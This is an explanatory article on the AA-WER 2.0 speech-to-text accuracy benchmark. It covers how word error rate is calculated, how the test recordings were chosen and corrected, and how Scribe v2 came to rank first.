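# AA-WER 2.0: How Artificial Analysis Measures Speech-to-Text Accuracy, and What Scribe v2's First Place Shows

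## The release of February 2026 and how word error rate works

Speech-to-text models, also called automatic speech recognition (ASR) models, turn recorded or live speech into written words. Companies use them to take meeting notes, to let programmers dictate instructions for code, and as the first stage of voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with customers. Buyers want to know how often each model gets a word wrong. AA-WER is one measure of this, a single percentage that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis calculates for each model from a fixed set of English recordings, with lower scores being better.

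Artificial Analysis released version 2.0 on 18 February 2026, the date on its announcement, *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). The version history in its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* also gives February. Some accounts place the release in March, probably because of press coverage such as The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, which was online by 1 March and doesn't give the release date. Artificial Analysis has since changed how it cleans up text before scoring, in version 2.1 (April) and the current version, 2.2 (May).

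### Artificial Analysis and the companies it ranks

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis in 2023 as a side project. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and needed to know which language model was good enough for each step. By his account, hardly anyone was testing the models independently, and nobody was measuring accuracy alongside speed and cost. The site went public in January 2024. Two years later, when the founders appeared on the Latent Space podcast episode *Artificial Analysis* (2026), they had just over 20 staff. The company is based in San Francisco and lists among its backers the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, and Shawn Wang, who conducted the podcast interview.

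Artificial Analysis's website is free to read. The founders told Latent Space that the company makes money from large companies that subscribe to reports and advice on which AI technology to use, and from companies that build AI and pay for private benchmarking of their own products. It also offers small organizations a subscription at a listed price of $417 a month per seat.

Artificial Analysis works with companies of the kind it ranks. It invites "model labs looking for private benchmarking and launch support" to get in touch, and it builds benchmarks jointly with some labs. In September it launched an alliance for testing AI in cyber defense, with NVIDIA and IBM among the partners (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on a benchmark for office work with complex visual files (Artificial Analysis, 2026). NVIDIA and Google both have models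 in the AA-WER ranking. ElevenLabs, whose Scribe v2 came first, appears with Google and Mistral AI in a list of organizations that have publicly cited Artificial Analysis, but this is not a list of customers.

Artificial Analysis states in the questions and answers on its subscription page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, that "Providers cannot pay for results, methodology changes, or listing on the website." Hill-Smith said in the interview that no one pays to be on the site and that the work would be useless if it were not independent. He also said that a lab could give Artificial Analysis private access to a better model than the one it sells. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis repeats its tests through accounts that do not carry its name, and it tells the labs that it does so. Hill-Smith said that none has objected, since each lab wants to be sure its competitors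 cannot cheat either. He was talking about tests of language models. For speech, Artificial Analysis states only that it tests the providers' public-facing interfaces directly.

This policy rules out paying for a better place, but labs can still buy private tests from Artificial Analysis, and those that do might learn more about how it designs the public ones. Nothing suggests that this happened with AA-WER. Still, outsiders can rerun only the public recordings that make up half of the score, and they have to trust Artificial Analysis on the other half, which comes from a private set.

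### Counting the errors

Word error rate, or WER, compares a model's output with a reference transcript, the human-checked text of what the speaker said. There are three ways for the output to go wrong. A *substitution* is a wrong word in place of the right one, a *deletion* is a missing word, and an *insertion* is an extra word. The rate is the number of all three together, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript:

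WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Artificial Analysis illustrates the formula with the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", which an imaginary model transcribes as "cat is on the big mat".

Both versions have six words, so it is tempting to compare them position by position: "the" with "cat", "cat" with "is", and so on. That gives five mismatches out of six, because the missing first word has pushed the next few out of step. Nobody reading the two sentences would say that the model got five words wrong. The remedy is to line the texts up in the way that needs the fewest edits:

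| Reference | the | cat | sat | on | the | – | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | cat | is | on | the | big | mat |
| Error | deletion | | substitution | | | insertion | |

Three errors over six reference words make a WER of 50%.

A program finds this alignment by computing the minimum number of edits that turn one text into the other. This number is called the Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965. The usual method fills in a grid, with the reference running down the side and the output along the top. Each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the reference words up to that row into the output words up to that column.

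| | (start) | cat | is | on | the | big | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| the | **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| cat | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| sat | 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| on | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | **2** | **3** | 4 |
| mat | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

There are three ways to reach a cell. A step down skips a reference word (a deletion) and adds one error. A step to the right accepts an unpaired output word (an insertion) and also adds one error. A diagonal step pairs the two words, adding no error if they are the same and one error (a substitution) if they differ. The program calculates all three totals and keeps the smallest. For example, in the cell where "sat" meets "is", the diagonal step from the "cat"/"cat" cell gives 1 + 1 = 2, while a step from above or from the left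 gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the cell gets a 2.

The bottom right cell gives the number of errors in the whole sentence, 3. To identify them, the program retraces the steps that led there, shown in bold in the grid. The path starts with a step down for the missing "the", then takes a diagonal step that adds one error at "sat"/"is", and near the end steps right for the extra word "big".

In this example only one path gives three errors, but often several paths tie for the minimum. Suppose the speaker said "very good" and the output reads "good morning". The difference can be counted as two substitutions, or as one deletion ("very") and one insertion ("morning"), and the total is two either way. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (August 2025) makes the general point that the same minimum can be split into kinds of error in more than one way.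 So if a vendor advertises a low number of insertions, that number can depend on how the scoring program breaks ties, though the WER itself cannot.

### Rates above 100%

WER can exceed 100% because of insertions. Substitutions and deletions can't total more than N, since each uses up one word of the reference transcript, but a model can insert any number of extra words. If the speaker says only "yes" and the output is "yes I think so", there are three insertions and one reference word, so the WER is 300%.

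The exact condition follows from writing N differently. Every reference word is either correct, substituted or deleted, so N = S + D + C, where C is the number of correct words. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of speech recognition as a yardstick for audio clean-up software, gives the formula in this form:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ (S + D + C)

S and D appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction exceeds 1 exactly when I is larger than C, meaning the output has more extra words than correct ones. A model that returns nothing scores 100%, all from deletions, which is a better score than that of a model that returns a long stretch of invented text.

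Whether that is fair depends on what the transcript is for. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) discusses an older example of two telephone information systems. One returns a wrong word for every word the caller says and has a WER of 100%. The other has a WER of 200%, as it would if it returned two wrong words for each spoken one. A typist correcting the transcripts by hand would have twice as much to do with the second, but the two are equally useless to the caller. An alternative measure, the match error rate, also adds insertions to the denominator, so it can never exceed 100%, and both systems score 100%. The cat sentence would score 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, instead of 50%.

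For good models, the choice between WER and match error rate hardly matters. Thirty errors in 1,000 words give a WER of 3.0% and a match error rate between 2.9% (if every error is an extra word) and 3.0%. The difference becomes large only for models that few people would consider buying, or for single recordings that a good model transcribes very badly.

A more serious limitation, at any level of accuracy, is that WER counts every error the same. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) treats this as both the attraction of WER and its weakness. The measure is simple to apply because nobody has to judge how bad a mistake is. But a transcript with the wrong person's name gets the same score as one with a verb where the name should be, although a reader would stumble over the verb and might never notice the wrong name. A wrong digit in an account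 number also counts the same as "a" in place of "the", so two models with the same WER may differ greatly in how useful they are to a bank.

The formula also doesn't define what counts as a word. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a paper on dictation software, reports an ordinary WER and a stricter one that treats each punctuation mark as a separate unit and counts a wrong capital or a missing comma as an error. For Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words, it counts characters. For AA-WER, by contrast, Artificial Analysis runs both texts through a normalizer before counting errors. This program removes differences of format, such as capitals or "25" versus "twenty-five". A WER therefore means little without its counting rules, and figures from different tests are seldom comparable.

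### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

The same caution applies to two versions of one test. Artificial Analysis introduced AA-WER 1.0 in September 2025 and used it until February 2026. It drew on about six hours of audio from three public datasets: AMI-SDM (meetings), VoxPopuli (European Parliament speeches) and Earnings22 (calls where companies discuss their results with investors).

Artificial Analysis gave three reasons for replacing it. None of the widely used public datasets that it knew of concentrated on people talking to voice agents, one of the fastest-growing uses of the technology. Public recordings may also have found their way into the models' training data. And some of the reference transcripts were wrong, so that a model lost points for writing down what the speaker had really said. Version 2.0 made five changes:

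- It added AA-AgentTalk, a private set of 469 recordings of the kind of speech people direct at voice agents.
- It corrected the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22.
- It dropped AMI-SDM, whose transcripts had too many errors to repair without a great deal of guesswork.
- It brought in a new normalizer, built on the one for Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-to-text model.
- It set new weights: 50% for AA-AgentTalk and 25% each for VoxPopuli and Earnings22.

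The new version has about eight hours of audio. It uses different recordings, corrected reference transcripts and a new normalizer, so a model's score could change considerably between versions even if the model stayed the same. A lower error rate on version 2.0 than on 1.0 therefore doesn't show that the model improved.

These were the five lowest overall scores at the release, as Artificial Analysis gave them:

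| Place | Model | Developer | AA-WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 2.3% |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.9% |
| 3 | Voxtral Small | Mistral | 3.0% |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.1% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 3.2% |

The Decoder, citing a post on X, lists the same top three but puts Gemini 3 Flash fourth with 3.1% and Scribe v1, the predecessor of Scribe v2, fifth with 3.2%. The discrepancy is a tenth of a percentage point and does not affect the top three. For the lower places, the announcement is the better source because it comes from the publisher itself. The order at the top has since changed. In September, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reported second place for a new Microsoft model.

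Scribe v2's error rate of 2.3% is about 23 errors in 1,000 words, and Gemini 3 Pro's 2.9% is about 29. Scribe v2 made roughly a fifth fewer errors, a lead of 0.6 percentage points. Only 0.3 points separate second place from fifth.

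## Choosing the test recordings

The eight hours of English audio behind AA-WER come from three sources, and they differ both in the length of the recordings and in how freely people speak in them. Artificial Analysis breaks them down as follows:

| Dataset | Kind of speech | Recordings | Length of each | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Prompts read aloud, mainly requests to voice agents and other AI programs | 469 | 8–109 seconds | about 250 minutes | 50% |
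| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 | 5–38 seconds | about 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 6 | about 14–22 minutes | about 115 minutes | 25% |

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the same recordings. The weights nearly match each dataset's share of the audio (52%, 25% and 24%), so the weighting has little effect on the result. The small number of earnings calls matters more, because only six calls make up a quarter of the score. Each counts for about 4%, as much as about 40 average clips from AA-AgentTalk. A single executive with an unfamiliar accent could noticeably change a model's result on Earnings22.

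The VoxPopuli speeches date from 2009 to 2020, according to the *VoxPopuli* page in the documentation for VoxKitchen, a speech-data toolkit. The average clip in AA-WER lasts 11 seconds, about a sentence or two of formal speech.

AA-WER uses a small sample of Earnings22. VoxKitchen's *Earnings-22* says the full dataset has 119 hours of audio in about 125 files, with speakers from 27 countries. The average file lasts almost an hour, about three times as long as the recordings in AA-WER. Artificial Analysis doesn't state whether it chose unusually short calls or parts of longer ones. This matters because the style of speech changes during a call. *Earnings25* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of earnings calls from Bloomberg, describes executives presenting prepared remarks and analysts asking unscripted questions, with occasional overlap between speakers. The one excerpt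 that Artificial Analysis prints is an executive's opening statement. If the other recordings also come mostly from the start of calls, even this dataset consists largely of people reading.

### How Artificial Analysis made AA-AgentTalk

AA-AgentTalk began as a set of written prompts, generated to resemble what people say to voice agents and in other settings where speech-to-text is spreading. Artificial Analysis does not state whether people or a language model wrote them. They fall into six categories:

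| Category | Share | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agents and call centers | 40% | Customer support, complaints passed to a supervisor, booking an appointment |
| Instructions to AI agents | 20% | Coding, research, writing, data analysis |
| Industry jargon | 15% | Finance, healthcare, insurance, law, engineering |
| Meetings | 10% | Client, technical and company meetings |
| Consumer and personal | 10% | Shopping, entertainment, smart-home commands |
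| Media | 5% | Podcasts, documentaries, panel shows, sports commentary |

Since AA-AgentTalk counts for half of the score, call-center prompts make up roughly a fifth of AA-WER. Having people read prompts aloud suits some categories better than others. A programmer dictating an instruction to a coding agent speaks alone and often knows in advance what to ask for, so a read prompt comes fairly close to real dictation. A recording of one person reading a line from a panel show has the show's vocabulary but lacks the other speakers.

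Artificial Analysis then recruited participants to read the prompts. Each recorded several prompts, from different categories, on their own devices and in their usual surroundings. About 64% of the devices are laptops (mostly using the built-in microphone), about 19% are phones and about 15% are desktop computers. The participants belong to 17 accent groups. They speak naturally in 75% of the recordings. For the rest, Artificial Analysis assigned one of seven other styles: fast, slow, quiet, loud, tired or yawning, slightly out of breath, or changing in volume. About 30% of the recordings have background noise, and the others come from quiet rooms.

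The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, but the device percentages all fit a total of 117 people, with 0.9% standing for one person, 2.6% for three and 47.0% for 55. The fit isn't perfect, because the percentages add up to slightly more than 100%. A total of 117 would mean about four clips per person and about seven people per accent group. The 469 clips would then be less varied than clips from 469 different people, since a model that has trouble with one voice will probably have trouble with all of that person's clips.

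The transcripts went through three rounds of checking. Participants first compared the text with their own recording and could edit the text wherever they had strayed from the prompt. Artificial Analysis then reviewed about 1,300 recordings and kept 469, making sure that each transcript matched its audio. Finally, its staff approved or corrected each transcript by hand.

Discarding almost two-thirds of the recordings makes the reference transcripts more trustworthy, but it may also have made the test easier. Artificial Analysis doesn't break down its reasons for rejecting recordings. If staff tended to reject recordings whose words they couldn't make out, the test lost some of its hardest speech.

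### The meeting recordings that Artificial Analysis dropped

The meetings in version 1.0 came from the AMI corpus, which contains 100 hours of English meetings recorded in three rooms with different acoustics. Most of the speakers are not native, according to the data archive OpenSLR. In two-thirds of the material, groups of four play a fictional design team planning a new remote control, as Idiap's *AMI Meeting Corpus* explains. Some microphones were close to the speakers and others were further away. AMI-SDM uses a single distant microphone (SDM).

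Artificial Analysis judged that the AMI transcripts could not be reliably corrected. The original transcribers had aimed for verbatim text, and their rules, set out in AMI Corpus' *Transcription*, required them to keep grammatical mistakes and forms such as "gonna". But when several people talk at once, far from the microphone, two careful listeners may well write down different words. A reference transcript with that much guesswork is of little use for a test in which the best models get only 2% or 3% of words wrong.

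Removing the AMI meetings left AA-WER without a dataset of free-flowing group conversation. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the paper on a public ranking of speech-to-text models, classes these recordings as spontaneous speech. Earnings22 is now the only dataset in AA-WER where several people talk to one another, and it makes up a quarter of the score.

A large share of errors also occurs in overlapping speech. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) broke down the errors of several systems on NOTSOFAR-1, a public set of meetings. Segments with overlapping speakers made up 32% of the total and accounted for about 90% of the errors. The study's error measure also counts correct words assigned to the wrong speaker as errors, so the share might be lower for ordinary WER. Even so, a test made up mostly of recordings of single speakers leaves out much of what makes meetings difficult to transcribe.

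Artificial Analysis does use conversations in a separate test of diarization, which means working out who said what. That test has 97 conversations of two to eight people, about 6.8 hours in all, including some of the NOTSOFAR-1 meetings. It scores only whether a model assigns speech to the right person, so a model could do well and still transcribe the words incorrectly. The results do not count toward AA-WER.

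### Reading aloud and talking freely

People who phone a company break off and start again, interrupt, and answer questions with one word. Someone reading from a script does few of these things unless the script calls for them. AA-AgentTalk does contain at least one self-correction. In a published clip, a caller gives an account number as "A A C, excuse me, A C C", followed by digits. Either the prompt included the slip, or the reader made it and Artificial Analysis kept it.

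*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildASR, a benchmark for measuring how accurately models transcribe speech under the conditions in which voice agents are used. The researchers built it from recordings of real people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and tested seven models on it. Three of these are close to the top of the AA-WER ranking: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Scribe v1. For English, the seven models averaged a WER of 4.1% on read sentences and 19.9% on conversations, before the researchers added any noise or distortion.

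That is almost a fivefold difference, but spontaneous speech doesn't account for all of it. The read sentences and the conversations come from different datasets, with different speakers and probably different microphones and transcription habits. One or two very poor models can also raise the average error rate. Bad audio is an unlikely explanation, at least for the benchmark as a whole, because people who transcribed WildASR samples had an error rate of only 4.7%.

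Tay and colleagues also tested utterances of fewer than six words and speech that stops in mid-sentence or mid-word, as happens when a voice agent wrongly decides that the caller has finished. Together with their results for children's speech, the English error rates were:

| Model | Read sentences | Short utterances | Cut-off speech | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | 73.9% | 10.6% | 18.2% |
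| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8% | 38.7% | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 64.4% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Scribe v1 | 3.6% | 57.2% | 12.9% | 29.3% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 4.2% | 39.8% | 12.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8% | 40.7% | 13.0% | 26.7% |
| Nova 2 (Deepgram) | 6.0% | 43.2% | 13.5% | 27.4% |

The order of the models changes from column to column. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Transcribe tie for first place on read sentences. On short utterances, GPT-4o Transcribe is the best of the seven and Gemini 3 Pro is the worst, while on cut-off speech Gemini 3 Pro is the best and GPT-4o Transcribe is the worst. So the choice of recordings can affect which model ranks first, as well as the error rates.

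The most worrying gap for AA-WER is short utterances. "Yes", "the second one" and "stop" are everyday replies to a voice agent, but AA-AgentTalk has none, because its shortest clip lasts eight seconds. Tay and colleagues suggest that such short sounds give a model little information, that models built on language models add a plausible continuation, and that developers often remove very short clips from their training data. In one case the speaker said only "Yeah", and the model's output was a statement that it could not listen to audio files. In another, the clip contained only the first four words of a sentence about Putin, and the model made up the rest. A few invented words are enough to push the WER for such a short clip far above 100%.

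AA-AgentTalk also seems to lack telephone audio, but this is less of a problem. Artificial Analysis lists phones among the recording devices but doesn't mention sending audio over a telephone line. When Tay and colleagues put the sentences read aloud through a standard landline codec, which discards the higher frequencies, the error rate of Gemini 3 Pro rose from 2.8% to 2.9% and that of Scribe v1 from 3.6% to 4.2%. Qwen2-Audio was the only model whose error rate rose sharply, from 5.8% to 48.3%.

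A fairer comparison of reading with free speech uses the same people for both. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* did this with learners of English, who read single sentences aloud and also told a story in their own words. The lowest match error rate (the variant of WER that can't exceed 100%) was 5.4% for the sentences, from Whisper, and 6.3% for the stories, from Rev AI. This gap is far smaller than in WildASR. The Decoder reported that Rev AI was near the bottom of the AA-WER ranking at the release, with 6.1%, though that may have been a different version of the model.

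Telling a story is still a monologue, so *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match for customer-service calls. For its 129 hours of recordings, 156 people played agents and customers. Each pair agreed on a topic and a rough scenario beforehand but had no script. Twelve open models transcribed the calls, with average error rates from 7.9% to 18.5% when people had cut the audio into segments by hand. Whisper Large v3 scored 10.7%, compared with 4.2% on AA-WER.

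Overlapping voices can't explain much of this, because each speaker had a separate audio channel. Accents explain part of it. In the same kind of unscripted call, with automatic segmentation, the models' error rates averaged 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for general American and 14.8% for Singaporean. AA-AgentTalk has a different mix of accents, and the announcement gives one score for the whole set rather than one for each accent. The two tests also follow different scoring rules, so the figures for Whisper don't isolate the effect of reading aloud.

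AA-WER's own results are consistent with this. At release, the lowest error rate of any model was 1.6% on AA-AgentTalk and 1.7% on VoxPopuli, but 4.1% on Earnings22, which has the most back-and-forth between speakers. Earnings calls also contain many figures and company names, which could explain the higher error rate, so this is weak evidence on its own.

Together, the studies suggest that unscripted speech alone makes transcription only somewhat harder, but that conversation, with its fragments, interruptions and very short turns, makes it much harder. A company should therefore expect more errors from live callers than AA-WER indicates. Neither Tay and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues tested Scribe v2, so it is unknown how many more errors it would make.

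### The case for read prompts

Artificial Analysis still had good reasons to use scripts. A script lets the organizer decide what people say, so AA-AgentTalk can include account numbers, drug names and file names in chosen proportions. Someone who collects real calls can't control what they contain. A second person can also read the same script, so that only the voice and the equipment differ. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), a study of a patient with impaired speech, the researchers re-recorded the patient's scripted conversations with unimpaired speech to get a like-for-like comparison. They couldn't do this for the spontaneous conversations, since nobody can repeat one and keep it spontaneous, so they had to use recordings of other people.

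Scripts also make for reliable reference transcripts, because the checker starts with a nearly correct text and only has to look for departures from it. Unscripted speech takes much more work. Beck and colleagues used 85 professional annotators and several rounds of review. They then used a speech recognizer to find the 10% of segments where its output differed from the transcript with the highest confidence, and annotators found small mistakes in about 40% of these. At least about 4% of all segments therefore still had a mistake after review. Scribe v2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is six words in 1,000, and errors in the reference transcripts could easily obscure a difference that small.

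Privacy also makes real calls hard to use, because they are full of names, addresses and account details. Role-play avoids this problem, and Beck and colleagues told their speakers to invent plausible details where necessary.

Having real people read the scripts was a better choice than generating the audio with a text-to-speech program, which would have been cheaper. Tay and colleagues used such a program to recreate their recordings of children, word for word. Whisper Large v3 got 3.7% of the words wrong in the synthetic version and 21.7% in the real one. Children are an extreme case, but the wording was identical, so the whole difference came from the sound of the speech. The participants in AA-AgentTalk read prepared scripts, but their recordings still have natural accents, breathing and background noise.

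Scripts may favor some models over others. Beck and colleagues warn that read speech can give an advantage to systems with strong language modeling, especially if they saw the text during training. The prompts in AA-AgentTalk are private, so models should not have seen them. But written sentences are usually tidier than spoken ones, which would make them easier to predict for a model that is good at guessing the next word.

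A test can include both read and free speech. In May 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added private English recordings from two data companies, about 10 hours of read speech and 19 hours of conversation. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the site gives each model one average for scripted speech and another for conversational speech. Appen (2026), which supplied some of the recordings and sells data of this kind, reports that models tuned to clean read speech do substantially worse on the conversations. Separate scores let a buyer see this gap for each model. AA-WER could also show it if Artificial Analysis added a set of role-played calls, though this would require much more transcription work.

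### English only

All the recordings are in English, and a good rank in English does not reliably predict a good rank in other languages. In tests by Tay and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio had the highest error rate of the seven models on accented English, at 6.8% of words. On regional varieties of Mandarin it had the lowest, at 7.5% of characters, while the other six ranged from 37.9% to 62.5%. Gemini 3 Pro had the 62.5% rate, though it got only 3.0% of words wrong in accented English.

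## Correcting the reference transcripts

The parliamentary speeches and earnings calls in AA-WER came with transcripts that other people had written. The scoring program counts every difference between the reference transcript and the model's output as the model's mistake, even when the transcriber made the mistake.

In one VoxPopuli clip that Artificial Analysis prints, the speaker opens with "Thank you Mr President" and then complains about a procedure. The original reference leaves out "Thank you" and has 16 words, while the corrected one has 18. (The corrected text also has "it's" in place of "it is", but the normalizer expands contractions, so both count as two words.) Suppose that one model writes down everything and another drops "Thank you":

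| Output | Against the original (16 words) | Against the corrected text (18 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 insertions, 12.5% | no errors, 0% |
| Without "Thank you" | no errors, 0% | 2 deletions, 11.1% |

Under the original reference, the less accurate model gets a perfect score. In another clip, the speaker says "the opinion of AFET", meaning the Parliament's foreign affairs committee, and later "third countries". The original reference has "the AFET opinion" and "third counties". Scored against it, a faithful transcript has three errors in the first phrase and one in the second, a word error rate of 17.4% (four errors in 23 words).

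*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study from the voice-AI company Hume AI, reports that VoxPopuli's references systematically leave out the opening "Thank you". The study found the same omission for parliamentary recordings from June 2026, so it looks like a habit of whoever prepares the Parliament's texts.

To find other errors, Lebryk and colleagues had four speech-to-text models transcribe the VoxPopuli test set and flagged the places where all four differed from the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 probable errors (about 3% of the words) in 745 clips (40% of the total). The reference had a wrong word in 586 cases, a missing word in 441 and an extra word in 86. A model that has a word error rate below 3% on the uncorrected test must therefore be reproducing some of the transcribers' mistakes.

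### The rules and the judgment they need

Artificial Analysis went through the transcripts by hand and changed them to match what the speakers said, except for words that a speaker broke off:

| Problem | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference has a misspelled or misheard word or a wrong contraction | Replace it with the spoken word | "counties" becomes "countries" |
| The speaker repeats a whole word | Keep the repetition, or add it if it is missing | "the the" |
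| The speaker breaks off inside a word | Remove the fragment | "evac- evacuate" becomes "evacuate" |
| The speaker makes a grammatical mistake | Keep it if the choice of word is clear | |

It left capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "um" alone, because the normalizer removes them from both texts before scoring.

Replacing wrong words is usually the easiest of these tasks, since "third counties" makes no sense in a speech about which countries are eligible. But a reviewer who relies on meaning may also "correct" a slip that the speaker made. The rule on grammar is meant to prevent this, but following it depends on hearing small endings. In "he walked to the door", the "-ed" runs into the "t" of "to", and with an accented speaker two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether the speaker said it.

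Repeated words and word fragments are harder to tell apart than the rules suggest. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), a study of people who stutter, includes a human transcript that reads "i had the th the th th therapy". Under Artificial Analysis's rules, a reviewer would delete the three instances of "th" and keep both instances of "the", but would first have to decide which sounds were whole words.

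Fragments also have no agreed spelling. In another of the study's clips, the human transcriber wrote "bur" before "bureaucratic" and a model wrote "bu". Artificial Analysis removes fragments because of this ambiguity, but a model that writes "bu bureaucratic" then gets an insertion error for a sound the speaker made.

### The effect on error rates

After the corrections, the average model's error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and by 5.6 points on Earnings22. Artificial Analysis names the models that gained most on each dataset and on both together, and the one that got worse:

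| Model | Developer | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | Rev AI | −5.4 | not given |
| Nova-3 | Deepgram | −5.2 | not given |
| Whisper Large v3 | OpenAI | −5.1 | −6.4 |
| Voxtral Small | Mistral | −4.6 | −6.4 |
| Voxtral Mini | Mistral | −4.1 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | not given | −6.9 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 | NVIDIA | not given | −7.4 |
| Qwen3 ASR Flash | Alibaba | not given | −7.7 |
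| Chirp 2 | Google | +1.4 | not given |

These are large changes for models that now get only a few percent of words wrong. Voxtral Small scored 1.8% on the corrected VoxPopuli, so it must have scored about 6.4% on the original, and roughly 70% of its apparent errors came from the reference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Earnings22, the same calculation gives about 11.3% before and 4.4% after. (Both assume that Artificial Analysis used the same normalizer each time.)

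The corrections also changed how the models compare with one another. On VoxPopuli, Rev AI gained 6.8 points relative to Chirp 2, a large shift given that the five best models overall are within 0.9 points of each other. The opening courtesy probably explains part of this. When Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open models on clips that begin with it, Whisper Large v3 and Voxtral Mini wrote it every time, so the original references had raised their error rates. Five other models never wrote it, and a corrected reference raises their error rates instead.

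Artificial Analysis gives no reason for Chirp 2's higher error rate. The model may tidy speech, or it may have learned to reproduce VoxPopuli's wrong references. No model got worse on Earnings22.

### A second correction of the earnings calls

The fall on VoxPopuli is close to what one would expect if about 3% of the reference words were wrong, as Lebryk and colleagues estimate. For Earnings22, the nearest comparison is an independent correction of transcripts from the same source, published in April by Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) in *Contextual Earnings-22*. Most of them work at Argmax, a speech-to-text company whose system appears in their results.

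They were mainly interested in names. They used GPT-5 to pick out people, companies and products in the transcripts of 55 calls, located each mention in the audio and cut out the 15 seconds around it. Reviewers then compared the text with the recording. This produced 760 clips. Reviewers had to correct words in 29.5% of the clips they reviewed, 411 words in all.

Some of the errors were serious. One transcript gave the name of the bank "BRI Danareksa" as "BRI Benelexa". In another call, the executive said "who will give you an overview of the third quarter and", but the transcriber wrote "who is" followed by a tag for inaudible speech. A model that transcribed those words correctly would have been counted as making ten errors against the original reference.

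Durmus and colleagues say that Artificial Analysis cleaned only "a very small subset" of Earnings-22 and that their own review covers much more. Their review does cover many more calls, 55 against six, but the difference in running time is much smaller, about 190 minutes against 115. They don't dispute any of Artificial Analysis's corrections. Their other criticism is that the cleaned set has no lists of names for testing models that accept a custom vocabulary, but AA-WER isn't designed to test this.

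The two corrections differ in size, however. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, 760 clips contain about 28,000 words. If the 411 changes cover all 760 clips, Durmus and colleagues changed about 1.5% of the words, even though they chose passages with names, where transcribers often make mistakes. Artificial Analysis's corrections, by contrast, lowered the average error rate by 5.6 points.

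The six calls may simply have had worse transcripts than most. But Artificial Analysis also changed the style of the references. Durmus and colleagues kept fragments, as in "we'll all- we'll open", and the original transcript of that passage has them too. A model that leaves out such fragments gets a deletion error for each one. Removing them from the reference lowers its error rate even where the original was perfectly accurate, so the 5.6 points probably overstate how many mistakes the original transcripts contained. (The "all-" in this example is also a good test of the rules. It could be the word "all", which stays, or the start of "also", which goes.)

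### Verbatim and tidied transcripts

Artificial Analysis keeps repetitions in its reference transcripts, so it scores models against a largely verbatim text. Many customers want tidier transcripts. Deepgram removes "uh" and "um" by default to make transcripts easier to read, according to *Filler Words*, a page of its technical documentation. This doesn't affect its AA-WER score, since the normalizer removes both words anyway. ElevenLabs offers an optional setting for Scribe v2, called No Verbatim, that also removes repeated phrases and stuttering. In *Scribe v2 just got an upgrade*, Reeve recommends it for meeting notes and subtitles. On AA-WER, each repeated word it removed would count as a deletion.

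The choice of transcription style can change an error rate considerably. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compared verbatim and tidied transcripts of the same recordings, with identical content words. The two versions differed by 3.7% WER for TED-LIUM, a public dataset of talks, and by 12.1% for the AMI meetings that Artificial Analysis dropped. Whisper scored 5.7% or 7.3% on the talks depending on the reference, although it missed the same 3.8% of content words. The effect on AA-WER should be smaller, because the paper's verbatim transcripts include the fillers and fragments that Artificial Analysis leaves out.

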